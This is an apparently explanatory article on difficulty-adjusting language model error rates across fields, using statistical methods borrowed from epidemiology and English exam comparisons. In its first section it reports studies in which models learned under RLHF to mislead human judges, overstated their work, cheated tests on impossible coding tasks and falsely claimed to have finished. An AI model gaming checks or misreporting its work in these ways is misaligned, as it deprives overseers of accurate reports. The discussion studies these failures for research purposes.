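# Adjusting for question difficulty when comparing language model error across fields

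## Why a higher error rate in one field may only mean harder questions

Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks cover several fields, such as law and physics, and score each one separately. A model's error rate is rarely the same in every field. If the physics questions in a benchmark are harder than the law questions, a model will probably get more of the physics wrong even if nothing went wrong in how it learned physics. Difficulty adjustment methods estimate how much of the difference in error rates comes from the questions themselves.

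Health statisticians have long faced the same problem. A region with many pensioners can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if people of any given age are no more likely to die there, so statisticians recalculate both rates for the same mix of ages before comparing them. Error rates can be recalculated just as easily for the same mix of question difficulty, but researchers can't look up a question's difficulty as they can a person's age.

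The problem matters for AI safety because some researchers attribute models' failures to how developers train them, and a difference in error rates between fields can look like evidence for that view.

### The inference from weak oversight

Once a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. People called raters see two or more answers to the same request and pick the best one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternatives shown, perhaps because it is clearer or more helpful.

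Suppose raters can check arithmetic but not tax law. They will tend to prefer the right answer in arithmetic, but in tax law they may prefer a fluent wrong answer just as often, and training then pushes the model towards more answers like it. Training is called weak oversight when raters cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone might reason backwards from the model's higher error rate in tax law and conclude that, because raters could not check the answers, their poor ratings must have produced the errors.

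In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a "systematically flawed human supervision signal" for some tasks will lead an AI system to make mistakes on those tasks, particularly mistakes that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. They are writing about AI systems that do safety research, but the mechanism does not seem specific to research and could also apply to exam questions in tax law.

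An experiment supports part of this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on a question-answering benchmark and by 18.3% on a programming one. The models were tested on the same benchmarks before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the rise. However, the increase was in undetected errors, and the experiment did not compare fields. Explaining a gap between fields also requires assuming that RLHF reduces errors in fields where raters can check.

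Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* offers a broader version of this explanation that doesn't involve raters. It argues that models improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can score any number of attempts automatically, such as mathematics and code, and more slowly at creative or strategic tasks. If so, a field could trail mathematics even if no raters were misled, simply because mathematics suits a kind of training that the other field doesn't.

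### Difficulty as a rival explanation

A field affects a model's error rate both through the quality of the ratings and through its questions, which may simply be harder. Statisticians call this confounding. A second cause varies with the one under study, so the totals alone are not enough to separate their effects. Here the two causes are likely to occur together, because a question that is too hard for the model is often too hard for the person checking the answer.

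Researchers who favour the oversight explanation describe the same mixture of difficulty and weak oversight. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt based mostly on work with two of Anthropic's models, describes outputs that overstate what the model did and play down what went wrong. Greenblatt attributes this primarily to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. But Greenblatt also reports that the problem occurs mostly on tasks that are larger or more difficult, as well as on tasks that a program cannot easily check. When these properties occur together, an observer can't tell which of them causes the problem. Greenblatt grants that for many of the examples it is unclear how much of the fault lies in the model's aims and how much in its capabilities.

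Bowkis and colleagues also note that such behaviour appears to get worse on harder tasks. In their extreme case, impossible coding tasks, they report that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Weak oversight may not fully explain these failures, because coding is one of the easier fields to check. Training may well have rewarded cheating, but the figures still suggest that failure rates can rise with difficulty even where good checks exist.

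A hard task can even look impossible to check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, released over three years, could reproduce an early AI safety experiment, and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole. The earliest attempts contained almost nothing that could earn a mark, and an observer in 2023 might have concluded that nobody could verify the task. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated the better attempts from the worse. A list of uncheckable fields based on what models produce in them may therefore partly be a list of hard fields.

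### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 5% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones wrong in every field. If 70% of the questions in field A are easy, but only 30% of those in field B are, the model's error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25% = 11% in A and 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 25% = 19% in B. The raw gap, which is the difference in a model's error rate between two fields before any adjustment, is 8 percentage points.

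The 8-point gap in error rate comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions. The share of hard questions is 40 points higher in field B, the error rate is 20 points higher on hard questions than on easy ones, and 0.4 × 20 = 8. A reader who saw only the totals and knew that raters had struggled with field B would have wrongly blamed the gap on weak oversight.

Now let the model really be worse in B, with errors on 8% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones.

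| | Error, easy questions | Error, hard questions | Share of easy questions | Raw error | Error with an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 5% | 25% | 70% | 11% | 15% |
| Field B | 8% | 30% | 30% | 23.4% | 19% |

The raw gap is 12.4 points, but it falls to 4 points if both fields have the same half-and-half mix of easy and hard questions. This smaller figure is the adjusted gap, the difference in error between questions of equal measured difficulty. Attributing the whole raw gap to oversight would therefore overstate the effect of oversight about threefold. Even the remaining 4 points could instead come from a shortage of training text in field B or a faulty answer key.

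An even mix is only one option. The model does worse in B by 3 points on easy questions and 5 on hard ones, and any mix yields a weighted average of those two numbers. A's mix would give an adjusted gap of 3.6 points, and B's would give 4.4. The choice hardly matters here, but it would if the model did better in B on easy questions and worse on hard ones, because two defensible mixes could then give gaps of opposite sign.

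In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark score as an average over whatever difficulties the questions happen to have. They argue for the even mix of difficulties when nobody knows where, between easy and hard, a difference in performance lies. An uneven mix gives too little weight to some range of difficulty, and the difference might lie in that range. They prove that only the even mix preserves the average difference in the worst case. Their theorem compares two models on one benchmark, but the algebra also applies to one model in two fields, provided both fields' questions are on a single difficulty scale. They don't recommend the even mix to people who know what they need, such as a law firm that wants a model for routine letters and should therefore weight the easy questions more.

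Difficulty is spread unevenly enough in real benchmarks for this to matter. Sun and colleagues examined 25 benchmarks in seven areas, from mathematics to medicine. In 10 of them, the questions' difficulties differed from an even spread by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range. But they rescaled each benchmark's difficulties separately to run from 0 to 1, so these figures don't show which areas are harder.

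MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 openly available models to estimate how hard each question is for models. They found that a question's subject alone predicts about 13.5% of the variance in difficulty, which is enough to distort a comparison of raw error rates. Most of the variation is within subjects, and this helps with adjustment. If one field had only easy questions and another only hard ones, there would be no questions of equal difficulty to compare.

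*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that models answered 62% of its English questions correctly and 48% of its questions in Indian languages. The paper doesn't attribute this 14-point gap to language, because the two sets came from different benchmarks and it cautions that they might differ in subject mix, difficulty and translation. It also reports separate comparisons for questions of similar difficulty. The same caution applies when comparing fields such as law and physics.

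### Facility and log-odds

In the worked example, the questions were already sorted into easy and hard. The simplest way to sort them is by facility, the share of a stated group of test takers who answer a question correctly. If 90 of 100 law students get a question right, its facility among law students is 90%. Facility depends on the group, since physics students would presumably produce a different figure for the same question.

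Percentage points are a poor measure of differences in accuracy near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% correct and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the second removes ten of every eleven errors. Many methods therefore use log-odds, also called logits. For a probability of success p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. At 90% there are nine successes for each failure, so the log-odds are ln 9, about 2.20. At 80% they are ln 4, about 1.39, and at 60% they are ln 1.5, about 0.41. The drop from 90% to 80% is therefore 0.81 logits, while the drop from 80% to 60% is only 0.98 logits, despite being twice as large in percentage points.

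Switching from percentage points to log-odds can change a conclusion. In the table above, the model's disadvantage in field B is 5 percentage points on hard questions and 3 on easy ones. In log-odds, the disadvantage is larger on easy questions, where 95% against 92% correct is a difference of 0.50 logits, than on hard ones, where 75% against 70% is a difference of 0.25. The claim that poor ratings do most harm on hard questions would therefore be right in percentage points but wrong in log-odds.

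Log-odds are still useful because they let difficulty cancel. In the simplest form of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty, θ − b. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions in several languages and assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty. Subtracting one language's log-odds from another's therefore removes b: (θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂. A law question can't be translated into physics, so comparisons between fields require measuring difficulty.

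### Hard for whom?

Adjusting for difficulty requires a measure of intrinsic difficulty, or how hard a question is regardless of which model is being tested. Researchers use at least three different proxies for it, and the choice affects what one can infer about oversight from the adjusted gap in error rates between fields.

A question may be hard for a group of people. Its facility, the share of those people who answer it correctly, measures this directly, while school grade or an expert's rating of "easy" or "hard" measures it indirectly. Most readers will have this kind of difficulty in mind, and no model's training can influence it. It is related to how well people can oversee a model, though, because novices who cannot answer a question often cannot check an answer to it either.

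A question may instead be hard for a group of models. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* scored each question by the share of other models that answered it correctly, leaving out the model under study so that its own errors would not define the difficulty. That precaution is not enough for comparing fields, because the models may share a weakness. If developers trained every model in the group on ratings from people who could not check answers about tax law, tax law questions would look hard for all of them, and an analyst who adjusted for that difficulty would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure.

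Questions that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of models and compared it with measures based on human judgement or on features of the question, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in a solution. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one mathematics benchmark and at −0.08 in another. Law and physics questions matched on school grade may therefore still differ greatly in difficulty for models.

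In the remaining sense, a question's difficulty is how demanding it is by a written rubric, whatever share of people or models get it right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics that rate a question on scales from 0 to 5 and above, one for each kind of ability, knowledge or other demand. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved without her knowledge might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They object to item response theory because its estimates depend strongly on which systems took the test. Their ratings don't depend on who took the test, but a rubric covers only the demands its writers thought of, so a question could rate low on all 18 scales even though nearly everyone who tries it gets it wrong.

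## Expert and novice accuracy as a difficulty scale

The most familiar of these measures of difficulty is facility, the share of people who answer a question correctly. An analyst can measure it among experts, who have trained in the field, or novices, who haven't. The choice matters because a low score means something different in each group, and because novice scores may partly reflect the weak oversight that the analyst wants to study.

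### Test takers and test conditions

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, matched its experts to the subfields of the questions. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) used 300 medical students who had completed psychiatry training, and randomly assigned each question to six of them. The students knew less than specialists, but they had all reached a similar stage, so it is clearer which population the resulting difficulty estimates describe. Even groups with similar descriptions can differ in accuracy. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* lists scores of 81.2% and 69.7% for two groups of PhD-level experts on the same set of science questions.

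The analyst also has to decide how long people get and what they may look up. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), the biology experts who provided the baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of short tasks that most people can do, allowed only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Either rule can be sensible, but a novice who can search the web only has to find and understand the answer. If law novices could search and physics novices couldn't, law would look easier than it is.

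*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how test conditions affect people's accuracy on 960 questions about images. In one condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Accuracy in the easiest and hardest of four conditions differed by 14 points overall and by 24 on one benchmark. Written exams allow much more time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to law or physics, but different time limits between fields could still create a gap in facility.

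Guidance on human baselines mostly concerns how people are tested and how the results are reported. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 review of existing baselines by Wei and colleagues found small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different questions, and missing estimates of uncertainty. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab recommends the checklist that Wei and colleagues drew up in response. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

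Many benchmarks lack the human data needed for this scale. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 had no human baseline and that only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. They recommend giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring, and reporting the number of people per question and how well they agreed. To compare fields, researchers would also need to keep the conditions the same in every field and publish results for each question, since a benchmark's average doesn't show which questions are hard.

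### From answers to a difficulty score

On multiple-choice questions, some of the correct answers that make up a question's facility, p, are lucky guesses. Suppose a share c of the group know the answer and everyone else picks at random among k options. Then p = c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives the correction for guessing:

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

After correcting for guessing, a facility of 70% becomes 60% with four options but only 40% with two. Without this correction, a field with two-option questions would look easier than one with four-option questions, even if people knew both fields equally well.

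Results from Kang and colleagues allow a rough test of the formula. They gave people 192 questions in two formats, one with two options and one with the original two to five options, for which chance was about 25%. In the unhurried condition, people scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original options. The formula corrects these scores to 47% and 44%, removing most of the 16-point difference. The corrected scores also agree to within about 3 points in the other three viewing conditions.

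The formula works less well when people don't guess at random. Someone who can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so the correction is too small. Someone with a common misconception does worse than chance, which makes the corrected share negative. For example, *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) reports an average facility of 24.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, on 147 four-option questions from Spanish specialty-training examinations. Non-experts in *SATA-BENCH* (2025) could choose "I don't know", which should reduce guessing and the need for a correction.

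The analyst then converts the corrected share, c, to log-odds and reverses the sign so that harder questions get higher scores: D = −ln(c/(1 − c)). A question that half the group know has a difficulty of 0, and one that 20% know has a difficulty of 1.39. The log-odds are infinite if nobody or everybody knows the answer, which happens often with small panels. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, 12 of the 40 questions were missed by all nine people on the panel, though the best model got 10 of those 12 right. A common fix adds half a correct answer and half a wrong one to every question. Before any correction for guessing, a question that nobody answers correctly then scores ln(9.5/0.5) = 2.94 with nine people but ln(3.5/0.5) = 1.95 with three, so its apparent difficulty depends on the size of the panel.

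Small panels also make every other score imprecise. If a share p of n people answer correctly, the standard error of that share, or its typical sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). When two of three experts answer correctly, this is √(0.67 × 0.33/3), or 27 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 21% to 94%, so the question might be hard or easy. Correcting for guessing among four options raises the standard error to 36 points. With the same two-thirds correct, the uncorrected standard error would be 19 points for six people, and reducing it to 5 would take about 89 people. The formula gives an error of zero when all three experts are right, but three experts will all be right about a third of the time on a question that only 70% of experts can answer.

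Averaging over many questions cancels some of this error, but not the part that comes from which experts were chosen. *HSSBench* (2025) had three experts in each of six fields, such as economics and history, answer multiple-choice questions. Field averages ranged only from 93.0% to 94.5%, while the three social science experts ranged from 91.8% to 97.1%, so a different choice of experts could easily have reordered the fields. Scores this high also do little to distinguish individual questions by difficulty. If the experts worked independently, all three were right on at least about 83% of the questions, and those questions would all get the same difficulty score.

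### The regression

The analyst now has a difficulty score for each question and a record of whether the model got it right. Let P be the probability that the model is right, and let F be 0 for questions in field A and 1 for questions in field B. A logistic regression fits

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂F

- β₀ is the model's log-odds of success on a field A question that half the group know, where D is 0.
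- β₁ is the change in those log-odds for each additional logit of difficulty. It should be negative. A value near zero would mean that the group's difficulties hardly predict the model's.
- β₂ is the adjusted gap in log-odds. A negative value means that the model does worse in field B.

Suppose the estimates are 2, −0.5 and −0.4. On a question that 80% of the group know, the model has a 93.7% chance of answering correctly in field A and 90.8% in field B, a gap of about 3 points. On a question that 20% know, the chances are 78.7% and 71.2%, a gap of 7.5 points. To report the gap as one figure in percentage points, the analyst predicts the model's accuracy in both fields for the same mix of difficulties and subtracts. Adding a term, β₃DF, would let the gap in log-odds change with difficulty too.

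Two refinements are often necessary. Models, like people, can guess, so their chance of success on a very hard question with k options falls to 1/k rather than zero. If the fields differ in their number of options, the analyst should build that floor into the equation. And if several models answer the same questions, their answers aren't independent, since one odd question can defeat them all. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can account for this dependence by giving each question its own random deviation from the predicted value.

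Adding D to the regression can change β₂ even when both fields have the same mix of difficulty, so the change in β₂ is not a reliable measure of how much of the gap difficulty explains. Suppose half the questions in each field are easy and half are hard. The model gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right in field A, and 90.5% and 33.3% in field B. Its odds of success are twice as high in A at either level, which is a gap of 0.69 logits. The overall scores are 72.5% and 61.9%, a gap of only 0.48 logits. Adjusting for difficulty therefore increases the gap from 0.48 to 0.69 logits, although the fields do not differ in difficulty. In percentage points, the gap is 10.6 both before and after adjustment.

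Medical statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* found the same false shift in simulations, and Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, note that simple differences in risk don't have the problem. To find how much of a gap was removed by adjustment, an analyst should therefore subtract the adjusted gap from the unadjusted one in percentage points.

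### What experts and novices each measure

If few experts are marked correct on a question, the question may be difficult, but it may also be ambiguous, or its answer key may be wrong and the experts right.

A field with many faulty answer keys will look harder than it is, both for experts and for models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many fields. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The faults differed by field. Among the questions they didn't pass at first, 37% of the mathematics answers were wrong, while in physics, engineering and the humanities they could not determine whether most answers were right. On questions whose wording or answer they revised, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. Some of that rise may come from the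 method, because they used models' answers to help find and repair suspect questions. Adjusting for expert accuracy removes part of the gap that faulty keys create between fields, but it treats the faults as difficulty, so repairing the keys is better.

The experts' wrong answers can help distinguish these cases. If most of them choose the same wrong option, the answer key may be wrong, but if their choices are spread across several options, they probably didn't know the answer. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, had eight chemists answer 600 questions. On the 414 questions that two or three of them missed, the chemists who erred chose different wrong options 77.5% of the time, which suggests gaps in individual knowledge. The figure would be more informative alongside a chance baseline, since two people guessing among three wrong options would also differ two-thirds of the time.

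*Humanity's First Exam* used a more direct check. Four people answered each question, and a reviewer sorted their wrong answers into human errors and faults in the question or answer key. The paper then dropped questions that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly. This filter is reasonable for a benchmark of easy tasks, but applying it in only one field would remove the hardest questions from that field's difficulty scale.

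Low novice accuracy may mean only that a question requires specialised knowledge. A biochemist might take five seconds to name an enzyme that almost no novice has heard of. Novice scores are therefore a poor guide to how hard a question is for someone who knows the field. They can also fall so close to chance that they no longer rank the questions. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a study of law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, people without special training answered 55% of two-option questions correctly, or 10% after correction for guessing.

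The difference between experts' and novices' log-odds of answering a question correctly estimates how much training helps with that question. The four questions below are invented, and their shares of correct answers are already corrected for guessing.

| Experts who know | Novices who know | Difference in log-odds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.81 | Easy for most people |
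| 90% | 10% | 4.39 | Routine, but only for specialists |
| 30% | 10% | 1.35 | Deep, ambiguous or wrongly keyed |
| 30% | 40% | −0.44 | The key may match a popular mistake |

The first two questions are equally hard by expert accuracy but 3.6 logits apart by novice accuracy, so a comparison between fields could change greatly with which group the analyst uses.

Few data sets report both expert and novice accuracy by field. *ExPerT* (2026) tested people with quizzes, scored out of 9, in chemistry, computer science and business. In chemistry, self-described novices averaged 5.1 and people who called themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3, a difference of about 1.2 logits and the widest gap of the three fields. Part of the reason chemistry looks harder than computer science from novice scores alone (5.1 against 5.7) is that training helps more in chemistry. The quizzes are short, the experts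 are few and the results are averages, so the data can't supply difficulty scores for a regression. García-Hidalgo and colleagues have larger numbers for the Spanish examinations, with both faculty and candidate results in four health professions.

### How adjustment can remove the effect under study

Adjusting for novice accuracy causes a further problem when the aim is to study oversight, because novice accuracy also partly measures how well raters could have graded the model. People often can't check what they can't answer. Suppose weak oversight causes extra errors in field B. The field affects what raters know, which affects the quality of their ratings, which in turn affects the model's errors. An analyst who compares only questions with equal novice accuracy is comparing questions that raters could check about equally well, so the comparison removes the effect of oversight.

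Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) explain in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* that controlling for a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts, blocks the effect the analyst wants to estimate. Controlling for something the mediator influences blocks part of it. Controlling for novice accuracy probably also blocks part of the effect. The novices in a study are not the raters who trained the model, but both groups' performance depends on what people without training know about the field.

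Suppose 90% of experts can answer any given question in fields A and B, while novices can handle 75% of the questions in A and 25% in B. Raters graded the model's answers accurately only on questions that novices can handle, and as a result the model gets 90% of those right and 80% of the others. It therefore scores 87.5% in A and 82.5% in B. Adjusting for expert accuracy leaves the 5-point gap unchanged, because expert accuracy is the same on every question. Adjusting for novice accuracy reduces the gap to zero, even though weak oversight caused all of it.

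The same scores could arise if oversight had no effect and the model had read less about topics that novices don't know. In that case, it would be reasonable to remove the gap by adjusting for novice accuracy. But because both explanations fit the same scores, a gap that disappears after this adjustment is not evidence against the oversight explanation.

A gap that remains after adjustment can't be treated as a minimum either, because adjustment can exaggerate a gap. Smit and colleagues simulated a study of education and breast cancer in which education reduced smoking but raised risk in other ways. Adjusting for smoking changed the difference in risk from 2 percentage points to 13. The equivalent here would be a field where raters checked answers unusually well but the model had little text to learn from. The good checking would hide part of the field's disadvantage, and holding novice accuracy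 fixed would exaggerate the gap.

All this assumes that people who can't answer a question also struggle to check an answer. The study by Recchia and colleagues supports a moderate version of this assumption. Its 192 participants first answered alone and then questioned a language model that they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answers. They moved towards those answers by 1.51 logits when the answers were right and by 0.80 when they were wrong. So they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but wrong answers still persuaded them. These averages over all the questions don't show whether the questions that novices found hardest were also the ones they checked worst.

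### Keeping difficulty and oversight apart

The natural way to address the over-adjustment problem is to use expert accuracy to measure difficulty and novice accuracy to measure oversight. The analyst first runs the regression with expert difficulty alone, so that β₂ is the gap between fields on questions that experts find equally hard, and then adds novice difficulty as a separate term. If weak oversight causes errors, then among questions that experts find equally hard, the model should do worse on those that novices find harder, and adding this term should shrink the gap between fields. Adding the terms in sequence lets the analyst see and interpret this shrinkage, which previously went unnoticed as a side effect of the adjustment. However, the gap could also shrink because the model has read little about obscure topics.

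Replacing novice accuracy with the difference between expert and novice accuracy doesn't avoid the problem. When the regression already includes expert difficulty, the difference adds exactly the same information as novice difficulty would, and β₂ is the same.

The reply also depends on who the raters were. If a developer hired doctors to rate medical answers, expert accuracy better indicates what those raters could check, and adjusting for it may remove an effect of oversight. An analyst who doesn't know who rated the answers in each field can't be sure which group's accuracy to hold fixed.

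Even when the raters were novices, the method needs questions on which experts and novices disagree. If expert and novice difficulty correlate at r, the variance of each estimated coefficient rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors grow by only 15%. At 0.9 they more than double, and at 0.95 the analyst needs about ten times as many questions for the same precision. Noisy expert scores make this worse, because novice accuracy then picks up difficulty that the expert scores missed, which can look like an effect of oversight. The same problem arises if novices fail nearly everything in one field and almost nothing in the other, because novice accuracy and field are then nearly the same variable.

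Expert accuracy of 90% in both physics and law need not mean that the questions are equally hard, because physicists answer the physics questions and lawyers answer the law questions. Adding more questions would make the accuracy estimates more precise but would not remove this problem.

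## Comparing fields whose test takers are different people

When two groups of experts score equally on different questions, the questions are equally hard only if the groups are equally able in some sense that applies to both. Suppose 60% of physicists answer a physics question correctly and 60% of lawyers answer a law question correctly. In the simplest model, the equal scores mean only that ability minus difficulty is the same in both fields. If the physicists are one logit more able than the lawyers, the physics question is one logit harder than the law question.

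An error of that size can reverse a conclusion. In the regression example above, each logit of difficulty lowered the model's log-odds of success by 0.5, and the model did 0.4 logits worse in field B after adjustment. If field B's experts are one logit abler than field A's, every question in field B is one logit harder than estimated. Correcting for this adds 0.5 logits to the adjusted gap, which changes from −0.4 to +0.1, so the model does better in field B. The regression can't reveal the error, because a constant shift in one field's difficulty is indistinguishable from a gap between fields.

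School examination researchers have argued about this problem for decades. In England, students usually take GCSE exams in 8 to 11 subjects at 16 and A levels in 3 to 5 subjects at 18. They choose many of these subjects, so different students take Latin and media studies. Yet universities and school league tables often treat the same grade in two subjects as equal.

### Candidates who took both subjects

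The simplest method compares the grades of students who took both subjects. *Common examinee methods* (Coe, 2007) gives the example of the 583,300 students who took GCSE English and mathematics in 2004. On a scale from 0 for a fail to 8 for the top grade, they averaged 4.76 in English and 4.46 in mathematics, so mathematics looks 0.3 of a grade harder. Because the same people took both exams, the two groups can't differ in social background, school or earlier attainment. But the students may have had better teaching in English, or worked harder at it.

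The result also depends on which students the analyst includes. Mathematics was 0.6 of a grade harder than English for girls, but only 0.04 of a grade harder for boys. Some pairs of subjects also have few students in common. About 43,000 students took physics and 35,000 took media studies, but fewer than 1,300 took both, and those who did were probably not typical of either group.

An analyst can include nearly every student by comparing each subject with all the others that its students took. This understates differences in difficulty if students tend to take hard subjects together. Chemistry, for example, would look average if most chemistry students' other subjects were physics and mathematics. Kelly's method, which dates from the 1970s, corrects for this. The analyst estimates each subject's difficulty, adds it to the grades in that subject, and repeats both steps with the corrected grades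 until the corrections shrink to zero.

Benton (2024), in *I reviewed all 866 of Ofqual's subject pairs visualisations*, applied Kelly's method to GCSE results from 2024. Russian came out 2.82 grades easier than mathematics, and engineering 1.21 grades harder. Comparing only one pair of subjects can mislead. Among the 11,860 students who took both biology and drama, slightly more got the top grade in biology, but the two subjects were almost equally hard when the analysis included all the pairs.

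Benton questions the rankings because the subjects ranked easiest were mostly art and less common languages, where many students probably draw on experience from outside school. A student who speaks Russian at home may do better in Russian than in any other subject, even if the exam isn't easy for a beginner.

### Matching on earlier attainment

Analysts can also compare students who have no subjects in common by matching them on earlier test results. Brylka and He (2025), in *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2024*, did this for Ofqual, England's exams regulator. They sorted GCSE students into ten equal bands by their test scores at the end of primary school. For each subject, they calculated the average grade in each band, then averaged the ten results. Like an age-adjusted death rate, this average allows for differences between the groups, and it estimates the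 average grade each subject would have if every student had taken it.

The estimate is right only if students who chose a subject would do no better in it than students with the same primary school scores who didn't choose it. This seems doubtful for subjects that students choose because they are talented at them. Primary school tests are probably also a poorer guide to ability in art than in mathematics, so matching students on those scores would remove less of the difference between them in art.

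The method also requires earlier results for every test taker. Ofqual's *Equalities analysis interactive report* leaves out GCSEs for 2025 because there were no data on the students' earlier attainment.

### One scale for all subjects

A third approach fits a Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, to all subjects at once. It treats each subject as one question in a long test and each grade as a step with its own difficulty. Coe published such an analysis in 2008, using the results of over 600,000 students who took GCSEs in 2004. According to Bramley's *Subject difficulty* (2011), Coe started with 37 subjects that many students took, removed ten that fitted the model poorly, and then added some smaller subjects to reach a final 34.

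Latin, German, Spanish and French came out hardest, while physical education, textiles, drama and media studies came out easiest. Some subjects were more than a grade harder than others. Art, music, some vocational qualifications and the fail grade did not fit the model. Coe also found that some subjects were harder for one sex than for equally able students of the other, a form of differential item functioning. These differences were small compared with those between subjects.

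A subject's relative difficulty also varied from grade to grade. In the 2013 exams, English was 1.26 logits easier than geography overall but 0.63 logits harder at the top grade, according to Ofqual's *Inter-Subject Comparability of Exam Standards in GCSE and A Level* (2015). A single difficulty figure for each field could therefore be wrong for both its easy and its hard questions.

Coe left art out, but Ofqual kept it in under a lenient test of fit and found it among the easiest subjects. Ofqual's fit statistic compares how far students' grades depart from the model's predictions with how far they should depart by chance, so the expected value is 1. Many researchers accept values from 0.7 to 1.3. Ofqual accepted anything up to 2, and the values for art's grades ran from 1.49 to 1.73. Whether art can be compared with French may therefore depend on the limit the analyst sets.

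Brylka and He also fitted a Rasch model to the 2024 results. The easiest and hardest GCSE subjects were 4.0 grades apart, compared with 4.9 in 2019. At A level the range was 2.5 grades, excluding Chinese, which had unusual results. The order of subjects was stable, and only one GCSE subject moved by more than five places in overall difficulty between 2023 and 2024.

The model also seems to detect known changes in grading. Ofqual adjusted the grading of GCSE computing in 2024, and computing moved 14 places towards the easy end at the top grade in one year. This is good evidence that the method can track one subject over time, when much the same kind of student takes it each year, but weaker evidence about differences between subjects, because different kinds of students take them.

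Different methods can also agree because they share the same error. Bramley (2014), in *Multivariate representations of subject difficulty*, applied Kelly's method and a Rasch model to 33 A level subjects, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.90. No subject moved more than three places from the previous year in the ranking by Kelly's method. But General Studies ranked as the third hardest subject, ahead of physics, and Bramley suggests that students may not have tried as hard in it. If students make little effort in General Studies every year, it will keep looking hard, whichever method the analyst uses.

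Brylka and He warn against concluding from such statistics alone that a subject is harshly graded. Their figures don't directly measure what a student must do to earn a grade, how demanding the subject is or how hard students work. Subjects may also differ in teaching time, teaching quality, student motivation and the kinds of student who take them. The Rasch estimates also depend on the assumption that one common ability underlies subjects as different as art and physics.

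### How choice alone can make a subject look easy

*The effect of subject choice on the apparent relative difficulty of different subjects* (Bramley, 2016) uses a simulation to show what can go wrong when students choose their subjects. The simulation had 10,000 students with scores in mathematics, physics, chemistry and art. Scores in the first three subjects correlated at 0.9 with one another but at only 0.5 with art. All four subjects had practically the same spread of grades, averaging about 4.67, so they were equally hard by definition. Each student then took only their two best subjects.

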